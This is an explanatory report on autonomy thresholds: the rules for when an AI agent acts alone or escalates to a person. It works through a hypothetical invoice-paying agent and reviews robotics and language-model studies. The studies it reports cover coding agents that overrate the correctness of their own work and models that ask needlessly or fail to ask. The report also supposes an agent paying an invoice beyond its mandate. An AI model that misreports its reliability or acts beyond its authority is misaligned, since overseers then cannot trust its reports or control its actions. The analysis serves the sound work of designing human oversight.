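# Symbiotic autonomy thresholds and the responsibility of organizations that deploy AI

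## What symbiotic autonomy is and who takes part in it

Symbiotic autonomy is an arrangement in which an AI system acts alone within its abilities and asks people for help beyond them, while also doing useful work for those people. The term comes from robotics. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea with CoBot, an armless office robot that could navigate corridors by itself but needed someone to open doors. The arrangement also fits much office software, including AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on other systems. A firm may let an agent pay its suppliers' invoices and have it pass the doubtful ones to a clerk.

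An autonomy threshold separates the doubtful invoices from the rest. It is the condition that a case must satisfy before the system may act without asking a person. When a case fails the condition, the system escalates it, which means handing the decision to a person. In this report, "symbiotic autonomy threshold" combines the robotics term "symbiotic autonomy" with this rule for when a system may act alone. The phrase is not a settled technical standard.

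Even "symbiotic autonomy", the part of the phrase that comes from robotics, is used loosely. Capobianco, Gemignani and colleagues (2016), in *Contexts for Symbiotic Autonomy*, treat it as a "general philosophy" of robot design and trace it partly to the Carnegie Mellon work and partly to an older line called symbiotic robotics. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a literature review built around the EU's AI Act, uses "symbiotic" for three design qualities (trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability), not for any rule about asking for help. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, reserves the word for an assistant that stays with one person over time, follows that person's situation and adapts to it. The invoice agent would not be symbiotic by Ferreira's definition, but it more or less is by the Carnegie Mellon one.

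### The CoBot robots

Later work credits the phrase "symbiotic autonomy" to *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010), although the phrase does not occur there. The paper describes a symbiotic relationship in which a robot performs tasks for people and they help it in return. Its robot leads a visitor through a day of meetings. The robot can plan a route through the building, which the visitor does not know, but it sometimes loses track of where it is. The visitor can open a door or read its label.

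A person can help the robot either by doing a task for it, such as lifting a cup of coffee, or by supplying what it needs to do the task itself, such as by clicking on a map to show where it is. The robot asks for help only when it lacks an ability, which in practice means when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. Each question also burdens the person, and the robot can take that into account when it plans. Rosenthal and her colleagues did not expect more learning to eliminate the need for help, since a robot without arms cannot learn to lift a cup.

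Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) first used the name "symbiotic autonomy" for the next robot, CoBot-2, in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*. They divided the people around the robot into two groups. "Task solicitors" book a job, such as carrying a parcel to another floor, and help because they want it done. "Task helpers" happen to be near the lift and are pressing the buttons anyway, so helping takes little effort. If nobody helped within five minutes, the robot emailed the research group.

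CoBot-2 completed 140 tasks in two weeks this way, and people who had never booked it still helped it in and out of the lift. Veloso and her colleagues read this as support for their model, that people help a robot so that it stays available to them. But the conditions favored the model. The evidence covers one building for two weeks, and in the first days occupants followed the robot around to see how it worked. A clerk who answers an invoice agent's questions, by contrast, does so because it is her job, and most of the benefit may go to her employer.

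### Sliding autonomy and approval of every step

Sliding autonomy is an older arrangement that superficially resembles symbiotic autonomy. Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006), in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, define it as bridging the gap between remote control by a human and complete robot autonomy. Heger, Hiatt and colleagues (2005), in *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly*, tested it on teams of robots that assemble structures. The robots did as many of the tasks as they could, and human operators took over when a task was hard to automate or something failed. The team became about as reliable as a remotely controlled one while keeping the efficiency of autonomous operation, but the operator's mental load grew in proportion to the gain in efficiency.

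Rosenthal and her colleagues distinguish symbiotic autonomy from sliding autonomy by who has control and who benefits. In sliding autonomy, the human can take the controls, and help goes only from the human to the system. In a symbiotic relationship, each side acts separately and gets something from the other, and the parties "do not control or direct each others' actions in any way". Systems of both kinds can ask for help, since Sellner and colleagues also studied operators who step in at the system's request. If an agent needed help with an invoice, a clerk under sliding autonomy would take over the payment and finish it herself. Under symbiotic autonomy, she would tell the agent which order the invoice belongs to, and the agent would finish the payment.

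A sensible firm wouldn't run its payments on the strict version, though, because the clerk must be able to refuse a payment and somebody must be able to stop the agent. Businesses therefore keep the exchange of help from the robotics work but drop the equality between the parties.

Symbiotic autonomy is easier to distinguish from approval of every step. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI applications, describes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the application cannot start any further action until a user confirms it. An invoice agent at that level would show the clerk every invoice, including the hundreds she would routinely approve. With a threshold, she no longer has to review those, but some payments then leave the account before anyone has looked at them, and most of the difficulty about responsibility arises from these payments.

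### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do, autonomy is what it does without requesting approval, and authority is what somebody has permitted it to do. People often confuse these three.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for separating an agent's autonomy from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a decision developers make rather than an automatic result of greater capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak agent can run alone on a narrow, simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day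 in the background has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

The invoice agent's authority comes from its mandate, the explicit grant of what it may do, for whom and within which limits. Access to tools does not extend that authority, even if the agent holds bank credentials that would let it pay anyone any sum. Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership, by which he means keeping the agent running and being able to shut it down. One party can grant the mandate while another owns the agent, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, but the distinction matters in practice because a firm may withdraw the mandate while the agent is still running on someone else's servers.

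Suppose the mandate covers invoices of up to 5,000 euros from suppliers already on the firm's list. If the scan of a 3,000-euro invoice is too smudged for the agent to read, the agent has the authority to process it but not the capability. The agent could process a clean invoice for 40,000 euros but has no authority to. If it pays that invoice anyway, it has acted autonomously without authority, even if the payment is accurate. If a cautious manager also sends every supplier's first invoice to the clerk, the agent has the capability and the authority to pay it but not the autonomy. A sound threshold lets the agent act alone only where it has both the capability and the authority, and often only in some of those cases.

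### The five user roles

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by what is left for the user to do. The last column below applies each level to the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | With invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on demand; the user plans and decides | The clerk processes each invoice and calls on the agent to find the matching order |
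| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, who can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent split the pile, and she can take any invoice back |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent works through the pile and asks her which budget an odd charge belongs to |
| L4 | Approver | Turns to the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | The agent pays, and she approves or refuses the payments that the firm has marked as consequential |
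| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything, and she can read the log or shut it down |

Other scales exist, and their terms can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one in which "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI, not the person. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels, numbered from zero and based on four dimensions of authority. The scale of Feng and colleagues suits this subject because it is based on what the person does, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses it to classify the risk of agents that organizations build for themselves.

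The levels describe roles, and a threshold governs the moves between them. In the L4 row, the clerk's role depends on which payments the firm counts as consequential. If it counts all of them, she is back to confirming every payment, and if it counts none, she becomes, in effect, an observer. On an ordinary day she may be an observer for two hundred routine invoices, an approver for twenty large ones and a consultant for the three that make no sense. The open questions listed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* include when an agent should consult its user and how it can reliably tell which actions are consequential, both of which concern where the threshold lies.

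An agent's level depends on how the user can intervene as well as on its threshold. At L5 the user can only intervene by switching the agent off, so an agent that never needs to ask is still not at L5 if the clerk can block its payments. Setting a threshold doesn't give the user a way to edit, pause or refuse the agent's actions, so the firm and the developer have to build those controls separately.

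Feng and colleagues also propose a test that assigns levels using a different kind of threshold. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If its success rate reaches a pass mark T, it rates as L5. If not, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at L4, then gives the fuller help of L3, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches T. The test measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, which is not quite autonomy as they define it. An agent designed to consult its user often would still rate as L5 if it could succeed without replies.

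### The people around the invoice agent

The firm is the deploying organization, which uses the AI system in its own work and decides what the system may do. Inside the firm, the agent pairs with the people who answer its questions, review its work or can stop it. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which works well for one person with one assistant. In the firm, that role is split between management, which gave the standing instruction to pay invoices, and the clerk, who answers the questions that result.

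What each party controls and knows is easiest to see in a single awkward case. The firm receives an invoice for 3,000 euros in the name of a supplier it has used for years. Every line is correct, but the bank account is new. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have copied its letterhead.

The agent acts first. It applies the threshold and either pays the invoice or escalates it. It has the invoice, the order, the delivery record and the history of past payments. If someone has built the check, the agent can detect that the account differs from last month's, but it cannot find out why.

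The clerk is the reviewer, who receives escalations and approves, corrects or refuses them. She can call the supplier on a number she trusts, and she may remember that the supplier was about to change banks. But she controls only the decisions that reach her. If the agent pays this invoice without asking, she probably won't learn about it until the real supplier complains.

The finance manager above her is the process owner, the named person who is responsible for the whole workflow and can change or suspend it. He sets the threshold and could send every change of bank account to the clerk. He also decides how many other duties she has while the queue fills up. He sees monthly totals, complaints and the errors that somebody caught, but not this invoice, and he may have only a rough idea of how carefully she reads the ones she approves.

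The executive approved the deployment, its budget and the outer limits of the mandate, and so accepted that some payments would go wrong. She knows the business case and what the finance manager and the developer told her about the risks, but she may never have watched the agent work.

The developer is a separate company that built the agent and the model inside it. It controls how the agent reads documents, which checks it can run and how it calculates any confidence score that the threshold relies on. It has test results that the firm may never have asked for, perhaps including how often the agent misses a changed account number. It does not know the firm's suppliers, and it learns where the finance manager set the threshold only if the firm tells it. It can also ship an update that changes how many invoices clear that threshold, even if no one at the firm has changed the setting.

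## The rule for when an AI system should act and when it should ask

CoBot asks for help when its estimated chance of success, p, falls below a threshold. For opening a door, p is zero, so CoBot asks at any threshold above zero. Driving to a meeting room is less clear-cut, because p changes with how sure CoBot is of its position.

Rosenthal and colleagues gave the robot CoBot two measures of how uncertain it is about its position. CoBot keeps many guesses about its position at once and updates them from WiFi signals. One measure is how far the guesses spread, with a limit the researchers set at 200 centimeters. The other is whether the guesses imply different next moves, such as turning or going straight. The researchers used these measures to build four rules for when to ask, and tested each rule on a schedule of twelve meetings, a route of 818 meters on a single floor.

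| CoBot asks when | Requests for help | Seconds spent waiting for help |
|---|---|---|
| The guesses are too spread out | 25 | 200 |
| The guesses disagree about the next move | 38 | 304 |
| Either of these happens | 62 | 496 |
| Both happen at once | 8 | 64 |

CoBot finished the schedule in 1,692 seconds without asking anyone for help. It took 1,653 seconds under the strictest condition for asking, which required both warning signs, and 2,015 under the loosest, which required only one. Help reduced the number of rooms and junctions CoBot overshot, so it spent about 1,519 seconds navigating when it could ask and 1,666 when it could not. But with 62 requests, waiting for help added far more time than the better driving saved.

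The strictest rule did well because it kept CoBot from asking questions whose answers would not have changed its next move. In a corridor, CoBot may be very unsure of its position, but every guess about where it is leads it to keep going. It never asked for help in a corridor under that rule, but did so at least ten times under each of the others.

The gain over full autonomy is small, though. The average wait per request is eight seconds under all four rules, which looks more like a fixed allowance than real visitors' response times. If each answer had taken about 13 seconds, the strictest rule would have lost its 39-second advantage.

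Rosenthal and colleagues also had five people who had never been in the building follow the robot through four meetings each. CoBot asked them all nearly the same number of questions. On a scale from −2 (too many) to 2 (too few), three visitors rated the number of requests at −1, one at −2 and one at 0. Four would use the robot again, and the fifth, who had given the −2, would do so if it asked less. Five people are very few, but their answers suggest that the same question bothers some people more than others. The thresholds in the corridor test did not account for how much a question bothers the person asked.

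### What a question is worth

A better threshold would depend on what a question costs and what it prevents. Four quantities are enough to calculate one:

- p is the chance that the AI system gets the case right alone.
- q is the chance of a right outcome if it asks. This covers the whole exchange, including the chance that the person misreads the question or the system misapplies the answer.
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly the person's time.
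- L is the loss from an error.

If the system acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the firm pays c for certain and may still suffer an error, so the expected cost is c + (1 − q)L. Acting alone is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − q)L.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p ≥ q − c/L.

The system can therefore act alone even when it is less reliable alone than with help, provided the gap is no more than c/L, the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error. Suppose that a question to the clerk costs 20 euros of her time and that q is 0.98. The agent should then act alone if p is at least 0.78 when an error would cost 100 euros, but p has to be at least 0.9796 when an error would cost 50,000 euros.

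*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold for the special case in which the person is always right (q = 1). The threshold is then 1 − c/L, and the paper proves that no other threshold has as low an expected cost, provided the system's estimate of p is accurate. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) allows for a fallible expert. A right answer in its experiment earns one point, so L = 1, and the system should ask when its confidence is lower than the expert's accuracy minus the cost of consulting.

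The assumption that the person is infallible matters most when the stakes are high. As L grows, the threshold 1 − c/L approaches 1. With a fallible person, it approaches only q. If asking the clerk leads to the right outcome nine times in ten, q = 0.9, and under the formula the agent can act alone at p = 0.9 however much money is at stake.

The comparison picks the better of two options even when both are bad, so it is not a safety standard. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, it favors acting alone even though the action is as likely to fail as to succeed.

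### A cap on the expected loss

A safety standard needs a limit that doesn't change when the alternative gets worse. Let R be the largest expected loss from error that the firm will accept on a single case. The firm first rules out acting alone if (1 − p)L exceeds R, and rules out asking if (1 − q)L exceeds R. If both options remain, the firm uses the cost comparison to choose between them. If only one remains, the firm uses it. If neither remains, the firm does not delegate the case to the agent or its clerk.

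Suppose the firm has raised the invoice agent's limit, and a 50,000-euro invoice arrives from a familiar supplier but lists a new bank account. The firm probably could not recover money sent to a fraudster, so L is 50,000 euros. A question costs 20 euros, the agent has a 0.93 chance of being right without asking, and the firm has set R at 1,500 euros. The table shows the calculation for a careful clerk and for a less reliable one.

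| | q = 0.98 | q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from error if the agent acts alone | €3,500 | €3,500 |
| Expected loss from error if it asks | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| The same, plus the cost of asking | €1,020 | €5,020 |
| Value that p must reach under the cost rule | 0.9796 | 0.8996 |
| Outcome of the cost rule alone | Ask | Act |
| Outcome with the cap of €1,500 | Ask | Do not delegate |

The agent and the invoice are the same in both columns. The only difference is that the clerk has become less reliable (the next section looks at why that happens), and the cost rule gives the agent more freedom as a result. A firm that overloaded its clerk could use this rule to justify leaving her out. The cap prevents that, because an expected loss of 3,500 euros is over the limit regardless of what the clerk would have done.

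When the result is "do not delegate," the firm still has to deal with the invoice. The finance manager might hold the payment until he has confirmed the new account with someone he knows at the supplier. That check has its own cost and error rate, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that it is better. If it can't bring the expected loss below 1,500 euros either, the firm has to choose between leaving the invoice unpaid and knowingly accepting more risk.

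The firm has to choose R, the expected harm it will tolerate, because R doesn't follow from p, q, c or L. Some harm remains even when every check works as intended. This residual risk is 1,000 euros on the invoice that the agent refers to the careful clerk.

A cap on expected loss also does not distinguish a 3 percent chance of losing 50,000 euros from a certain loss of 1,500 euros, although the larger loss might bankrupt a small firm. Such a firm needs a separate limit on L, and a maximum invoice amount in the agent's mandate roughly provides one. Because R applies to one case at a time, a thousand acceptable cases can add up to an unacceptable total loss. This is a problem for whoever sets thresholds across the organization.

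### Two published formulas

The cap is easy to leave out. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, write for the teams that watch an organization's computer systems for attacks. They calculate an AI system's degree of autonomy, A, as

A = 1 − (λ1C + λ2R)(1 − T).

Here C is the task's complexity, R is its risk (not the cap from the invoice example), and T is the analysts' trust in the system. All three range from 0 to 1, and λ1 and λ2 are weights. Human involvement is 1 − A.

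If T equals 1, the last bracket is zero, so risk and complexity have no effect. The system gets full autonomy for every task, however dangerous, with no human involvement. Trust that complete would be rare, because Mohsin and colleagues build T from explainability, past performance and the absence of uncertainty, and it reaches 1 only if all of these are perfect. But the problem also arises when T is well below 1. When the weights add up to 1, a task of maximum complexity and maximum risk gets an A equal to T, so trust of 0.95 produces autonomy of 0.95. The formula can also produce values outside its own scale. With both weights at 1 and no trust at all, the same task gets an autonomy of −1.

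Mohsin and colleagues don't intend to hand over dangerous work like this, and their wider framework keeps analysts in control of critical decisions, but the equation doesn't include that restriction. It would need an upper limit on A that falls as risk rises and doesn't increase with trust.

The AI Autonomy Coefficient sets a minimum level of autonomy rather than a maximum. Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, define it as the share of decisions that the AI makes alone. They are concerned about products that companies sell as AI while hidden workers do most of the job. They propose that a system reach a target, such as 0.8, before deployment, and they treat anything below 0.5 as human labor in disguise. In their one case study, an existing product scored 0.38. Its successor started at about 0.45 and reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering.

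This target sets a minimum level of independence. A buyer can use it to check whether a product really is automated, but it doesn't show how much a firm should let the product do alone. If the invoice agent pays 200 invoices in a day and passes 23 to the clerk, its coefficient is about 0.90, well above the target, even if 12 of those payments went to fraudsters.

Treating the coefficient as an autonomy threshold could even make things worse. The offline part of the test counts the decisions in which the AI's confidence exceeds a set level, so a developer can raise the score by lowering that level. The later live trial is harder to manipulate, because a person decides the same cases without seeing the AI's answers and every disagreement counts against the AI. But agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since a case counts in the agent's favor even if the agent and the clerk both accept a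 forged letterhead. Mairittha and colleagues concede that the 0.5 line may not suit fields such as medicine and aviation, where regulators may want much more human oversight.

### When the estimate of p is wrong

The calculations so far treat p as known. In practice it has to be estimated, often by the AI system itself. The system's estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the cases it rates at 0.9 go well.

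Suppose the agent estimates its chance of being right about the 50,000-euro invoice at 0.985, when the true figure is still 0.93. The estimate is above the cost threshold of 0.9796. The expected loss also appears to be under the cap, at 750 euros instead of 3,500, so neither safeguard stops the agent from paying. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, a constant bias in the estimate has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

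Overconfidence costs more than underconfidence here, though. With the careful clerk, the agent's overconfidence adds 2,480 euros to the expected cost of this invoice. An underconfident agent would waste 20 euros by asking her about an invoice it was just as likely to get right.

If the bias is steady, a developer can correct it by comparing past estimates with what happened and adjusting new estimates accordingly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a procedure. The model states its confidence as a number, a correction fitted on separate questions adjusts that number, and the system answers only if the result reaches a threshold. Otherwise it defers to a person. The system's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the invoice agent handled 800 of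 1,000 invoices alone and got eight of them wrong, its coverage would be 80 percent and its risk 1 percent. The developer picks a threshold that keeps the risk within a chosen limit.

*LoMASA* (2026) applies the same idea to an assistant that prepares price quotes for business customers, with a person as the final stage. It measures the model's confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because confidence stated in words tends to be too high. In either system, limiting the error rate is different from limiting the expected loss. A 1 percent chance of error means an expected loss of 50 cents on a 50-euro invoice and 500 euros on a 50,000-euro one, so a firm that sets a single error rate for all its invoices ignores large differences in expected loss.

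Estimates can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. An agent that succeeds at 35 percent of its tasks and always estimates its chance of success at 0.35 is calibrated, but no threshold can separate its successes from its failures. For a threshold to work, the estimates have to be higher for the tasks that succeed than for those that fail.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that coding agents overestimated the chance that finished work was correct and were poor at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Three models attempted 100 software tasks, then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 percent, while the true success rate was 35 percent. The figures were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Given one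 successful and one failed attempt, the reviewers would rate the success higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Drops in Claude's confidence during a task also did not predict failure well. Its confidence fell during 97 percent of the tasks, but it fell about as far on those that succeeded as on those that failed. A firm that escalated cases based on these drops would send its reviewers a nearly random selection.

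It helped somewhat when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs. The share of failed attempts that the agents rated at 70 percent or higher fell from 72 to 45 percent. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85 percent chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new data and gave it 25 percent, and the fix did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, and a simple statistical correction calibrated them better than the instruction did. The other two models seemed to get better at telling good work from bad, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

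### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

An agent can have a good estimate of p and still ask at the wrong times. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated estimating p from deciding when to ask by giving the model a figure for p. They took records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest canceled a hotel booking, and had eight language models predict each one. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. The model then chose whether to go ahead with its prediction or escalate. The researchers used these choices to calculate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

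The thresholds ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent, which means that some models would escalate most cases even if the stated accuracy were perfect. Model size did not predict the threshold. GPT-5-mini's was 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91 percent. A developer's update that swaps one model for another could therefore change how often the invoice agent asks the clerk. Without the accuracy statements, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition. The averages hid some errors. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated overall, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent, only because large errors in opposite directions canceled out.

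Stating in the prompt how much worse an error was than an escalation helped some models more than others. The researchers treated an error as four times as bad, which puts the correct threshold for acting at 75 percent confidence. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0 percent of cases without this information, 63.9 percent with it, and 78.8 percent when it could also reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent with both changes.

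Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised its share of correct decisions to nearly 100 percent, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. But the model had only learned to use p correctly, and could not reliably estimate it without the accuracy statement. When the researchers removed the statement, the model made up a figure that was usually too high, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it was right in only 48 to 68 percent of cases.

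You et al. ran a test in which a model needs neither p nor q to decide whether to ask. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions and could consult an expert, but lost points for doing so. At the largest deduction, a model that asked scored −0.5 or less even if the expert was correct, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored zero. Asking was therefore always worse than answering, but the models still asked in 20.8 to 94.1 percent of cases, depending on the model.

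The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect on how often the models asked. When asking was free and that accuracy rose from 60 to 95 percent, requests should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points under the cost rule. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. These were fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and the work of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggests that reasoning matters a good deal here. The problem extends beyond those seven models. In a wider run by You and colleagues with 46 models from nine developers, 16 asked more than half the time at the highest price.

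In other settings agents ask too little. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or made unclear. A database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could get each piece by asking a simulated colleague a specific question. Leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information from the start, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to work out what to ask. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026), reports a best result of around 30 percent.

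The test is harsh because an agent must clear up every gap to solve a task, and the agents missed many of them. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 uncovered 23 percent of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro uncovered 59 percent, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, uncovering 61 percent of the gaps with about half its questions relevant, but it solved only 39 percent of the tasks, compared with 91 percent when it had full information.

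The two experiments tested different skills. The experiment by You and colleagues listed help as a numbered option beside the answers, so a model only had to decide whether help was worth using. In HiL-Bench, an agent first had to notice that something was missing, usually partway through the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it uncovered fell from 61 to 11 percent. The same agent can ask needless questions when help is listed as an option and guess without asking when it isn't.

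For the same reason, the number of questions an agent asks is weak evidence of good judgment. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a usage study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which its coding agent stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. This gives some reassurance that the agent does ask, but doesn't show whether it asked about the right things.

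Training can improve this judgment. Trinh et al. rewarded a mid-sized model for finding gaps with relevant questions, and it got better at both asking and solving the tasks, including tasks in a field where it had not trained. You et al. got a quicker gain by taking the decision away from the model. In their trivia test, eight models could answer for themselves or use a stronger model's answer, and an ordinary program applied the cost rule to choose between the two. The program's choices earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own. The program did about as well with a single accuracy figure for each model as with a separate confidence estimate for each question.

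The invoice firm could likewise check a sample of past payments to find out how often the agent is right about each type of invoice, and have ordinary software compare that figure with the threshold. This method is weakest where it relies on the agent to sort the invoices. If the agent misses a changed account number, it files the invoice as routine, and the software applies the high success rate of routine invoices to a possible fraud. The firm can guard against known dangers with a fixed check that sends every change of bank account to the clerk, however confident the agent is.

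## What the human contributes and when oversight fails

A fixed check that sends every change of bank account to the clerk protects the firm only if she catches the frauds, and the developer that built the agent cannot know whether she will. For this reason, on one view, an autonomy threshold belongs to the pairing of an AI system and its reviewer, and no developer can supply the right threshold with the model. The argument has three premises: the safe threshold depends on q, the chance of a right outcome if the agent asks; q depends on the reviewer's skill, attention, information and time; and all of these change once the agent is in use. Each premise holds up to a point, and the evidence is weakest for the last.

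### How far the threshold depends on the reviewer

Because expected loss is capped, the clerk's reliability has little effect on when the agent may act alone. With a cap of 1,500 euros, the agent may not pay a 50,000-euro invoice alone unless p is at least 0.97, whoever the clerk is. If she is careful (q = 0.98), it is better to ask her until p reaches 0.9796. If she is less reliable (q = 0.90), the cap rules her out for this invoice, so the agent pays alone once p reaches 0.97. The choice of clerk therefore moves the threshold by about one percentage point. It matters much more for invoices below the threshold, which only the careful clerk can take.

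A developer can measure p by testing the agent alone, but this doesn't measure q. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* criticizes benchmarks for measuring little besides p. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which updates that made an AI more accurate could hurt the team's performance, because people came to rely on the AI too much.

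### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a person uses an AI's advice. They focus mainly on correlation neglect, the habit of treating two sources as independent when both rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose the agent escalates an invoice with a note that it looks genuine because the letterhead matches. The clerk sees the matching letterhead too and feels doubly sure, even though both judgments rest on the same letterhead, which a fraudster may have copied.

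Treating two related alarms as separate evidence can cause a very large error. In an example by Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent. After both, it is 83.1 percent if the alarms come from separate evidence. If the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its alarm adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 percent, but a doctor who overlooks the connection will believe it is 83.1 percent.

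In the full model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. Each source of information has a precision, which is higher the less its errors vary. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's own information and τA that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The expected loss is 1/(τ₀ + τH) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI's advice but ignores the overlap, it is

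1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

She would get the first term if everything from the AI were new to her. The second term is the penalty for overlap. The table shows the values for τ₀ = τH = 1 and λ = 2/3, where lower losses are better.

| Precision of the AI (τA) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
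| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

A person who ignores the overlap does worse with a weak AI's advice than without it. If the AI is as good as she is, the two together do better than either alone, but once τA passes about 1.11, the AI alone does better than the assisted person. Someone who allowed for the overlap would still do slightly better than the AI, so in this model assisted people do worse than the AI because they misuse its advice, even though they still have something to add.

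The amount of overlap decides which of these stages occur. If the person has less than half of the AI's information, she always does better with its advice than alone. Above one half, she does worse with advice from a weak AI. Above a higher limit (0.75 in this example), the assisted person is never the best choice, and the firm should switch directly from the unassisted person to the AI once the AI becomes better.

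Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. Their result is a theorem about an idealized person who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are, and the paper contains no new data. It also assumes that the AI's information keeps growing, but in the model an AI cannot learn more than its accessible sources contain. The agent may not have access to any document that shows whether the supplier really changed banks, while the clerk can find out with one phone call. If such facts decide the case, the agent may never overtake her.

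Under the model, if the agent asks the clerk about the invoice without giving its own verdict, she can't count that verdict twice, but she also loses whatever the agent noticed that she would miss. Amin and colleagues would rather train AI systems to predict what people overlook, and design screens that separate new information from what the person already has.

### Whether people and AI do better together

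In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the person alone where the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The experiments predate today's models, but the pattern fits the theory of Amin and colleagues.

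The effect of AI assistance also depends on who uses it. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, gave the same software to seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors in Norway. The share of examinations in which the inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent. For the experienced doctors, it went from 28.3 to 26.7 percent, which was not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less willing to use the software well, and that false alarms are tiring.

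So one AI system can have quite different effects when paired with different people. But the labels "experienced" and "inexperienced" are a poor guide to skill. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps in every phase, perhaps because they looked more carefully or because they overestimated the size of small ones.

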